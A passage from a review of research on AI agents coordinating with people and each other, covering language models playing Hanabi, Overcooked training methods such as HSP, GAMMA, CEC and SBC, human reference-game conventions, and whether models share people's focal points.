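DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average of the three-player baselines, but it played only 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000. When scores vary between 0 and about 20, an average over 100 games can easily be a point too high or too low, and DeepSeek-R1 led the improved clone by only 0.59 points. Off-belief learning, the strongest two-player method, was missing from the comparison because Dizdarević and colleagues didn't have a trained three-player version. The published instructions for DeepSeek-R1 also mistakenly list three hint tokens and eight lives instead of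 eight hint tokens and three lives, though they correctly state that the game ends when three lives are lost.

### Language models playing with copies of themselves

Language models were very weak Hanabi players a few years ago. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 lost all its lives in every game after scoring about 3 points. A later reasoning model, o3-mini, averaged 12 points with detailed instructions and didn't lose any games, but each average came from only three runs.

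*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), by Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, tested 17 models in games with two to five players. Each model played with copies of itself, usually for ten games at each team size. Models that reason before answering generally averaged more than 13 points, while the others averaged less than 10. The best averages were between about 15 and 18. Ramesh and colleagues also collected 80,699 game results that people logged on the website BoardGameGeek, and found that the best models scored about as well as the bottom quarter of human teams. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how well newer ones play.

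The models scored best when the program showed each one which colours and ranks every hidden card could still be, given the hints so far, and prompted it to calculate probabilities. In a harder version, the models had to work out the possibilities themselves and carry notes from one turn to the next. The average score fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of their mistakes therefore came from losing track of what players knew.

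These scores aren't comparable with those in the proxy challenge, because Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing the last life, while the proxy challenge doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games when given a simple prompt and paired with a copy of itself, but 5.43 with the human proxies under the stricter rule.

Ramesh and colleagues also teamed one Grok-3-mini with one to four copies of o4-mini. Playing with copies of themselves and using notes, Grok-3-mini had averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, whereas agents trained by self-play often score much worse when they change partners. One possible reason is that the models hadn't practised Hanabi together long enough to develop a private code. But the experiment tested only one pair of models, and neither played with a person.

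### One agent for two to five players

People who can play Hanabi with one partner can also play with four, but most trained agents can't, partly because the number of possible moves changes with the size of the team. A two-player game has 20 possible moves: playing any of five cards, discarding any of them, or giving the partner one of ten hints. With five players there are 48, because each player holds four cards and can give any of ten hints to each of four teammates.

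Sudhakar and colleagues solve this with an agent called R3D2, which reads the situation as text and scores each legal move separately, also from a text description. In simplified form, the value of move a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

where one network turns the situation into a list of numbers f(s), another turns the move into g(a), and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The actual agent also has a memory and processes the combined list further. Adding a player makes the description longer and adds moves to score, but doesn't change the network. The same agent can therefore train on games of every size at once.

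R3D2 learns by ordinary self-play, yet in two-player games it scored about as well with R3D2 agents from other training runs as with its training partner. A version that read text but kept a fixed list of moves did worse with new partners, so the text alone doesn't explain the improvement. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes symmetries easier to learn, since two situations that differ only in colour have nearly the same description. R3D2 also worked well with off-belief agents, and the version trained on all game sizes generally did better with other kinds of agent than the version trained on a single size. R3D2 became less reliable as teams grew, and the researchers didn't test it with people.

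### What Hanabi reveals about modelling other minds

Researchers often use Hanabi to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. The game suits this because a good hint depends on what a teammate already knows and how they will interpret it. But an agent can score well without modelling its particular partner. An agent trained with off-belief learning scored 21.04 with the proxies, using a policy it had learned before the game without data about human players.

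Predicting a partner's moves isn't enough for good teamwork either. An optional part of Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge measured how well agents predicted human moves. In the two-player game, the simple clone had the lowest prediction error of the baselines, 0.86, but also the lowest score, 2.12. The best response to that clone had an error of 10.82 but scored 19.41. The error measure heavily penalises an agent that is confident of a different move from the human's, even if that move would have been just as good.

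Low scores are also difficult to interpret, because a model that forgets a hint or miscalculates which cards remain will lose points even if it understands its teammates' intentions. The gap between language models and strong human players, which Ramesh and colleagues take as early evidence that the models are worse at theory of mind, may partly reflect such errors. Scores dropped when models had to keep their own notes, which suggests that these errors matter a good deal.

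Training on Hanabi can help a model play another cooperative game. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on rated Hanabi moves, then tested it on a game in which ten players try to make their guesses add up to a hidden target without seeing each other's guesses. Its success rate rose from about 61% to 72%. The model also got better at answering questions about long texts, so the training may have improved its ability to keep track of information in general rather than its understanding of other players.

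## What do the Overcooked experiments show about working with people?

In Overcooked, a person can see what the other cook is doing and work around it, so a team's score depends on how well the person adapts as well as on the agent. This makes it harder to tell whether the agent is cooperating well or the person is making up for its mistakes. Mistakes are harder to make up for in Hanabi, where a partner who misreads a hint can lose the game.

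### Training with a copy of human play

Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games between people for each of their five kitchens. They used some to build the training clone and the rest to build the human proxy. They trained one agent by self-play and another in a population of three, where the program regularly replaced the weakest member with an altered copy of the strongest. A third agent trained with the clone, but in most kitchens it began with self-play, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the work.

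The self-play and population agents scored far less with the human proxy than with their own training partners. The agent trained with the clone did much better with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, who each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two kitchens. Overall, it scored higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

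The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people learned the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents stuck to one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people could learn to stay out of the way. In Coordination Ring, these agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which people, apparently testing how the agent would react, mostly watched it or got in its way. With those games included, the clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The main result therefore applies best to cooperative partners, though an agent may also have to work with people who test its limits.

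Later researchers reused the kitchens, the recordings and the combination of a proxy test with a human trial. They also took up the questions of whether agents need human data at all and why the clone had helped, both of which the study left open. Fictitious Co-Play soon did better without any human data. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether the clone helped simply because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program that could handle any situation also did badly with the proxy.

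### Partners with preferences of their own

To prepare agents for people such as the cook who avoids onions, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduced hidden-utility self-play, or HSP. Each training partner has a private reward

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on record events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights w are random. A partner with a high weight for tomatoes and a negative one for onions will cook tomato soup even when onion soup pays better. It trains with a teammate who pursues the ordinary reward. The program then selects partners whose event counts differ most, adds others trained for the ordinary reward, and trains the final agent with all 36.

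The researchers proved that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward that can account for it. This is a weak guarantee, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every way of playing equally good. In practice, success depends on whether the designer has chosen events that people care about.

In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, HSP scored 277.9 with a scripted partner who only put tomatoes in pots, while the three competing methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as many points as possible. They preferred HSP by a clear margin. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, which it did an average of 1.41 times per game. It also scored about as well as the others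 with people who chose onions, so learning to help tomato cooks had barely lowered its scores with onion cooks.

In a kitchen with three pots, teams with HSP scored 383, compared with 317 to 324 for teams with the other methods. But in the two simplest onion kitchens, all the methods did about equally well with people. Preferences matter less when a kitchen allows only one sensible way to work.

### Generating partners from recorded games

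A population contains a fixed number of partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead trained a model that can produce new ones. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder. An encoder turns a recorded game τ into 16 numbers, z, that describe a player's style. A decoder uses z and the game so far, h, to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

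E[ the sum of log p(a | z, h) over all steps ] − β × D

The first part rewards accurate predictions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for z and a standard bell curve, and β sets its weight. When D is small, a z drawn at random from the bell curve usually gives a plausible player. The agent then trains with a newly drawn partner in every game.

The recordings can come from people or from an artificial population. Liang and colleagues used both. They trained the model on games from an artificial population, adjusted it with a small number of human games, and drew new partners from around the average z of the human games. They call this human-adaptive sampling.

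Eighty people played with nine agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder version with both onions and tomatoes, where a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table shows average scores.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | With tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA, from the same population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA, from the same population | 72.2 | 34.7 |
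| MEP | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, from the same population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, from human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, human-adaptive | 91.1 | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons that used the same data, but it couldn't supply strategies missing from the recordings. CoMeDi avoids combinations that could ruin a soup beyond recovery, such as a tomato cook with an onion cook, so its population contained no tomato cooks. The model trained on that population didn't learn to use tomatoes either.

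Human data helped more in the harder kitchen. The agent trained with a simple clone of human play beat all three population-trained agents there, although MEP had beaten it easily in Counter Circuit. Fictitious Co-Play used only eight training runs, compared with 32 in its original trial, so its low scores may understate what the method can do.

The human-adaptive agent scored highest in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in the harder kitchen was not significant (p = 0.43). The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the best competing methods, but the scores in its table give about 20% and 9%. Some of its p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which would be hard to get from a test that counted each of the 80 people once. The order of the agents is more informative than these figures.

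### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

Gessler and colleagues returned to the possibility that agents fail with strangers because they end up in situations they have never seen. They trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen. At intervals, they had agents from different runs play together, saved every tenth situation, and started more self-play from the saved situations. Agents never trained with partners from other runs, so they couldn't develop shared conventions with them.

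| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with strangers. Training from varied starting points nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Forced Coordination, and greatly raised cross-play scores in the other two kitchens. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures came from situations the agents hadn't met in training, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Both cooks can see everything, so an agent can do well without being able to interpret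 a stranger's signals. It can work out a good joint plan from the current situation and revise it when its partner does something else.

This conclusion is too strong for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. Walking clockwise or anticlockwise around the ring is a real choice between conventions, and an agent that knows every situation still doesn't know which way its partner will go. Gessler and colleagues also didn't test their agents with people, so we can't tell from their result how much of the trouble in human trials has the same cause.

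### Kitchens where the cooks know different things

Their new version, OvercookedV2, limits how far each cook can see and adds several ingredients. The game picks a recipe at random and displays it on a block that only a nearby cook can read. Some kitchens deduct points for delivering the wrong soup. The cook who knows the recipe has to get it across to the other, and Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen to test different ways of doing so:

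- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay a few points to press a button that shows the recipe to the other.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to work out a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can put the first ingredient in the pot and hope that the other takes the hint.

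Self-play agents scored about 145 to 195 with their training partners, often by placing an ingredient on a particular counter as a private signal. They scored very differently with strangers. The table gives average cross-play scores for two sizes of each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
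| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Varied starting points helped a lot in the original game, but here they left most of the gap in place. They worked best in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where the ingredient in the pot shows what to cook. No method did well in the protocol kitchens, where partners must invent a code after they meet. The Fictitious Co-Play population was small, so a larger one might do better. The in-context learners that Jing and colleagues later tested in OvercookedV2 also failed to adapt.

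### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

If unfamiliar situations cause many of the failures in the original game, an agent might learn to work with strangers by practising in many kitchens with a single partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this idea, which they call CEC. For a set M of kitchens, training looks for the policy π that maximises

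E[ J_m(π, π) ], with kitchen m drawn at random from M

where J_m is the expected return in kitchen m. This is ordinary self-play except that the kitchen keeps changing.

The first test of CEC was a small game where two players must go to different green squares. The squares and starting positions vary, so the players have to learn something more general than a fixed rule about who goes up and who goes down. CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.931 in a layout they had never seen, where a player that responded perfectly to its partner would have scored 0.955. They did better than agents that had trained in that layout by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play.

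For Overcooked, a program took the walls of one of the five original kitchens, placed the pots, ingredients, plates and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotated the result. It could produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Jha and colleagues kept the original five out of CEC's training and used them for testing. CEC had a higher average cross-play score there than Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its actions. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T had both trained in the test kitchens, and both scored nothing in 100 newly generated ones.

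In a trial with 80 people, half played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Teams with CEC scored significantly higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001). They scored lower than teams with E3T, but came close even though CEC had never trained in either kitchen. CEC also collided with people least often.

To add variety among partners, Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T's partly random partners, but the average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect that learning from varied kitchens and varied partners at once takes a larger network and more training.

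### Blocking part of the kitchen

CEC needs a program that can build new kitchens. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar effect without changing the kitchen. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination or SBC, picks a situation s̃ from earlier games and makes the training partner lose points for getting close to it. With one blocked situation, the partner's reward is

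R̃ = R − α / ( ‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε )

where R is the ordinary reward, s′ is the new situation, ‖s′ − s̃‖ is its distance from the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked situation has a cook standing in the upper corridor, the partner learns to go round the other way. The agent plays half its training games with such partners and half with copies of itself. It isn't told what is blocked and earns only the ordinary reward.

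Blocking the only route to the plates would produce a useless partner. SBC therefore estimates ΔV, the value lost by blocking each situation, and chooses situations to block with probability proportional to exp(−β ΔV). During training, β rises from 0 to 1. By the end, if blocking one situation loses 3 more units of value than blocking another, SBC chooses it about one-twentieth (e⁻³) as often.

Kang and colleagues tested SBC in a game where four agents must each reach a different one of four destinations. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign them. SBC averaged 957 in cross-play, while the next best method, Fictitious Co-Play, averaged 236. They also compared average cross-play scores in Overcooked:

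| Kitchen | SBC | CEC | Fictitious Co-Play | E3T | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 168 | 52 | 107 | 38 | 32 |
| Coordination Ring | 316 | 175 | 166 | 98 | 41 |
| Cramped Room | 256 | 219 | 227 | 165 | 187 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 81 | 140 | 105 | 10 |

Without the blocked partners, SBC's score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38, so they account for most of that score. However, Kang and colleagues tuned SBC's settings separately for each environment but ran the other methods from their official implementations. This probably favours SBC.

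Their results also differ from earlier ones. Fictitious Co-Play beat CEC in three of these four kitchens, although Jha and colleagues had found CEC better on average. Ordinary self-play scored 10 with strangers in Forced Coordination, where Gessler and colleagues had measured 138. Differences in networks and training settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of method, so scores from separate papers shouldn't be ranked together.

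In a trial with 40 people, SBC had the highest score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. Participants also rated it the smoothest to work with. Together with the CEC results, this is good evidence that varied situations can provide much of the benefit of a varied population of partners in the original Overcooked. CEC is the clearer example because it changes only the kitchen, whereas SBC uses imaginary obstacles to create different partners.

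### What people think of their partners

People don't always prefer the agent they score highest with. In Jha and colleagues' trial, people scored lower with CEC than with E3T but rated CEC better on seven measures of how they felt about their partner. They found it the most adaptable and consistent agent, and the least frustrating. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gave way to people even when their plan was poor, which is pleasant but lowers the score. Liang and colleagues found something similar in the kitchen with tomatoes, where the GAMMA agent trained only on human games scored lower than the clone-trained agent but got higher ratings from people.

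The seven ratings in the CEC trial rose and fell together, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 (this measure of agreement normally runs from 0 to 1). They may therefore reflect one general impression of the agent more than seven separate judgements.

Participants' comments suggest what creates that impression. One person in the GAMMA trial started leaving onions on the counter to save time, saw the agent do the same, and wrote that "it learned about my behavior". The agent's network didn't change during the game, so it could only respond in ways it had learned from earlier partners, but the participant felt understood. People also praised agents whose actions seemed logical and deliberate, and complained about partners that got in the way or carried onions around for no apparent reason. These comments bear on trust, but Liang and colleagues asked participants to rate coordination, adaptation,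 human likeness and frustration, not trust.

### From laboratory kitchens to other work

The trials tested short games in very small environments. Games with people often lasted about a minute, and the partners couldn't talk. About half of the participants in the GAMMA trial were new to Overcooked, and their scores rose as they played, so the results partly reflect people who were still learning the game. Participants were also mostly young, with 83% under 38 in the GAMMA trial and all of the HSP volunteers between 18 and 30. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* had only 25 people in its Overcooked trial.

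Agents that work well with people in one kitchen may not do so in another. Jha and colleagues also had people play with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents in a kitchen that the agents hadn't trained in. The agents couldn't cope with the new layout, and people rated them the most frustrating partners.

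## How do partners build a convention over repeated encounters?

In most of the Overcooked trials, a person and an agent played a few short games and never met again. Partners who keep working together can develop their own conventions. People do this easily in conversation, often without noticing.

### How a description gets shorter

In a repeated reference game, one person describes pictures so that another can pick them out, and the pair goes through the same pictures several times. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of students play with 12 tangrams, abstract black figures made from seven simple shapes. A screen separated the partners. One partner, the director, had the figures in a particular order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put an identical set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. They played six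 rounds, with a new order each time.

One director described the same figure in these words:

| Round | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the largest drop between the first two rounds. Matchers still put only about 2% of the figures in the wrong place. They also helped create the labels by asking questions or suggesting descriptions of their own. The share of placements that took only one simple description and an "okay" rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

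In a later experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992, *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*) replaced the matcher after six rounds. The table shows how many words directors used per figure just before and just after the change.

| What the new matcher did during the first six rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director, listening and seeing the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 11.3 | 22.6 |
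| Listened in the same room without seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Did something unrelated elsewhere | 8.2 | 30.4 |

With a complete newcomer, directors went back to long descriptions, though not quite as long as the 40.7 words they had used at the beginning. They had already worked out what the figures looked like, but they couldn't assume the newcomer would also see an ice skater. Hearing the labels didn't help a matcher who hadn't seen the figures they referred to.

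The matcher on video had the same information as the one at the table, but directors gave the video matcher longer descriptions. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that people are more confident of sharing knowledge with someone who took part in the conversation, even silently. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of a complete newcomer. Each row covers only eight groups, the video groups came from a different university, and the difference in time was significant but the difference in words was not quite (p < 0.07).

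### Beliefs about one partner and about everyone

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain these results with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which a speaker has beliefs about what words mean to a particular partner and about what they mean to people in general. Let φₖ be the meanings that partner k gives to words, Θ the pattern of meanings in the community, and Dₖ what the speaker has seen partner k say and do. Then

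P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well a set of meanings explains this partner's behaviour. The second measures how likely those meanings are for someone from the community, and the third is the speaker's earlier belief about the community. Every conversation therefore changes the speaker's beliefs about both the partner and the community, but the speaker learns much more about the partner.

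Suppose you think that "the ice skater" is equally likely to be a label that 80% of people would understand or one that only 20% would. Before you meet anyone, the chance that a partner will understand it is 50%. After several rounds with your first partner, you are almost certain that this partner understands it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the label is widely understood rises to 0.8, so the chance that a second partner will understand it is

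0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the second partner also understands the short label, the speaker's estimate of the probability that a third will understand it is 0.76. A speaker who wants to be 75% sure before using the short label will go back to a long description with the second partner but start with the short label with the third. Speakers hardly go back to long descriptions at all for familiar words such as "dog", because they have already used them successfully with many people.

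The model also explains why descriptions start long. A speaker chooses words to maximise

(1 − w) × log L − w × c

where L is the probability that the listener picks the right figure, c is the number of words and w is the weight on brevity. Suppose there are two figures, and each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the right one to the listener. A single word misleads the listener 45% of the time. Using both misleads the listener only if both are wrong, which happens 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20% of the time. If they conflict, the listener ignores them and guesses. As successes make each word more reliable, the second is no longer worth the effort.

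Both people here are learning at once, unlike an agent working out the type of a fixed partner, so they can draw opposite lessons from a mistake. If the speaker uses a word for a circle and the listener picks a square, the speaker learns that the word means "square" to the listener, while the listener learns that it means "circle" to the speaker. If both adapt, they may misunderstand each other again. The model reduces this problem by giving recent events more weight. In Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, each trial counted 0.8 times as much as the next, so one from ten trials earlier had about a tenth of the weight of the latest. The simulated pairs learned to understand each other, and early chance successes determined which word meant what.

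In a test of the model, 92 people in groups of four each played a reference game with the other three members in turn. Descriptions became shorter as a pair kept playing and longer again when partners changed, but opening descriptions also became shorter from one partner to the next. Labels became more alike across the group, even between people who weren't currently playing together. A model that kept separate beliefs for each partner couldn't explain the shorter openings, and one that treated all partners alike couldn't explain the return to longer descriptions.

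Each group was closed and had only four people, so it made sense to reuse labels with new partners. By the third game, each person's new partner had already played with both of that person's earlier partners. People would have less reason to reuse labels in a large city.

### Separating the task from the partner

Artificial agents can use a similar division. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, gave an agent one network module for the task and a separate module for each partner. The policy with partner i is

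πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) × gᵢ(a | z) / Zᵢ

where g is the task module, gᵢ the partner module, z the task module's summary of situation s, and Zᵢ a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A training penalty keeps g close to the average of the agent's policies with all its partners.

Suppose only lever 1 gives a reward in one situation, while levers 2 and 4 give equal rewards in another. If half the training partners pull lever 2 and half pull lever 4, the task module learns to choose lever 1 in the first situation and to give levers 2 and 4 equal chances in the second. With a partner who always pulls lever 2, that partner's module makes the final choice, lever 2. When a new partner arrives, the agent starts a new partner module but keeps the task module, so it already pulls lever 1 in the first situation and needs to try only levers 2 and 4 in the second.

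Shih and colleagues first checked whether people carry conventions from one task to another. They had 23 pairs play a lever game five times and then a modified version. In one part of the new game, the same two levers gave rewards, while in another part a different two did. Pairs chose the same lever on their first try more often where the rewarded levers hadn't changed, which suggests that they were still following their old convention.

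In the lever game, a block-placing game and a one-colour version of Hanabi, agents with both the separate modules and the penalty generally adapted to new partners faster than agents with one shared policy or with separate modules alone. However, the agents were given their partner's identity, and the partners didn't adapt in return. The theory also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choice in another. That assumption fails for a Hanabi code that matches five colours to five card positions, because anyone who knows four of the matches can work out the fifth.

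### How many games does adaptation take?

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measured how fast agents adapt in full two-player Hanabi. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points that an agent misses while it learns to play with a fixed partner:

R_T(i, j) = T × C*ⱼ − E[ C¹ᵢⱼ + C²ᵢⱼ + … + Cᵀᵢⱼ ]

T is the number of games, Cᵗᵢⱼ is agent i's score with partner j in game t, and C*ⱼ is the best possible score with that partner, which Nekoei and colleagues set at 25. An agent that scores 10, 15 and 20 in three games has a regret of 75 − 45 = 30. A low regret can therefore come from a good start as well as from fast learning, so the researchers also reported scores after different numbers of games.

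The agents in the test were trained by off-belief learning or by one of two self-play methods, independent Q-learning and value decomposition networks, each with and without other-play. The agents selected as partners played well with their own training partners but often badly with each other. In one set, an off-belief agent scored between 3 and 8 with the four partners trained by other methods. During the test, every agent kept updating its network by independent Q-learning.

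All the methods needed millions of games to adapt well. With the most varied set of partners, agents trained by off-belief learning and by independent Q-learning started with similar scores. The Q-learning agent was ahead after 20,000 games, but the off-belief agent had overtaken it by 200,000. Coordinating well in first encounters with agents trained the same way therefore didn't make an agent adapt quickly, but ordinary self-play didn't solve the problem either. Adding other-play to the self-play methods lowered their scores after adaptation.

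None of these agents had practised adapting, unlike those trained by meta-learning. Better settings for the learning program helped, but adaptation still took at least thousands of games. Updating a network's weights from game scores may be too slow a way to build a convention, whereas a person can learn what "the ice skater" means from one successful exchange. The protocol kitchens in OvercookedV2 require this faster kind of learning, within a single game.

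### Do language models shorten their messages?

A language model can keep a whole conversation in its input, so it can in principle adapt without changing its weights. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) used a reference game with four similar pictures and six rounds to test five models that process both text and images. It compared them with recordings of 54 pairs of people playing the same game.

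With only the basic rules, none of the models shortened its descriptions as people do. The descriptions from GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus got longer, while IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5 mostly repeated themselves. Telling the models to give only as much information as the listener needed made GPT-4 and Claude briefer, but they kept changing their words. Explicitly telling the models to use shorter messages led to the same problem. Changing words matters because a listener who has learned "the ice skater" has to work out the meaning again if the next message is "the dancer", even though it is just as short.

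GPT-4, Gemini and Claude behaved roughly like people only when Hua and Artzi told them to shorten their messages, reuse words from earlier ones and stop changing a message once it was as short as possible. Those instructions describe how to build a convention and are of little use outside this game. GPT-4 was better at understanding a partner's shorthand than at developing its own. As a listener, it became more accurate over the rounds, much as people do.

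The listener in the speaking tests was GPT-4, not a person, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Training on large amounts of human conversation didn't automatically produce this habit in those models, but newer models may behave differently.

### How a convention spreads through a group

Researchers use the naming game to study how a group arrives at a common convention. Members meet in pairs, and each proposes a name for the same thing, trying to match the other. They then change partners and use what they remember of past encounters to guess what the next one will say. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015) had large networks of people name unfamiliar faces this way, pairing each person with a random, anonymous neighbour in every round. Since players couldn't recognise their partners, they couldn't keep a separate convention for each one. Such experiments provided the first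 evidence that people can arrive at shared linguistic conventions spontaneously, according to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which extends the approach to groups of language models.

A group can end up with a much stronger preference than its members started with, which is one form of collective bias. For example, if everyone uses the name that most of their last five partners used, a name that starts with 55% of the group rises to about 59% after everyone has updated once, then to 67%, 80% and 94% over the next three updates. Copies of a single language model may be especially prone to this because they are likely to share a slight preference at the start.

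A committed minority, whose members never change their name for the thing, can overturn an established convention. In the same simplified game, when the minority is 10% of the group, the share using its name settles at about 11%. A minority of 25% wins over enough people in each round to persuade still more in the next, and its name eventually takes over. The threshold depends on memory. If people simply copied their last partner, even a tiny committed minority would win in the end, because only its members would never switch.

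*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* reports that controlled experiments with people support a threshold of about 25% for a minority to change a convention. Observations outside the laboratory range from 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership to as little as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes, but they are harder to interpret because other influences may have helped the minority.

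### When an old convention gets in the way

A convention from one partnership can harm the next if an agent assumes that everyone shares it. In simulations by Hawkins and colleagues, speakers who treated all partners alike kept using old labels with new partners, and the share of labels that partners agreed on fell from 99% to 85% after the first change of partner. People showed no significant drop. Starting again with every partner is also wasteful, because it discards labels that the new partner already knows.

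How cautious an agent should be depends on how much harm a misunderstanding does. Suppose a short label takes 8 words and a full description takes 30. If the listener always notices when the label is unclear and asks for the full description, trying the label first uses 8 words, plus 30 more whenever it fails. This saves words on average if the chance of success is above 8/30, or about 27%. In Hanabi, the partner can't ask what a hint means. If a hint gains one point when the partner understands it but loses the equivalent of three when they misread it, the player should use the old convention only if the chance of success is above 75%.

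## Do language models find the same options obvious as people and as each other?

Language models learn from text written by people who already share many conventions, so they may not have to develop every convention from scratch. For example, two models choosing a meeting place in New York might both pick Grand Central Station, as a person might, because they were trained on many passages about the city's landmarks. An agent trained from nothing would have no reason to prefer one place to another. If models do make the same choices, human text would give artificial agents a shared background that they otherwise lack with new partners.

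Matching people and matching other models are separate abilities. If every model chose the first option in a list, models would match each other whenever they saw the same list but would often fail to match a person.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues asked more than 20 models the 28 questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. Their main analysis covers seven models that anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B from OpenAI. They kept the three instructions from the human experiments (pick, guess and coordinate) and asked each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random option orders.

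The table shows the average normalised coordination index, where 1 is chance and 5 is perfect agreement on a question with five options. Each model column combines answers from one model family. The "culture" prompt told the models they were in the city where the human experiment took place.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
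| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

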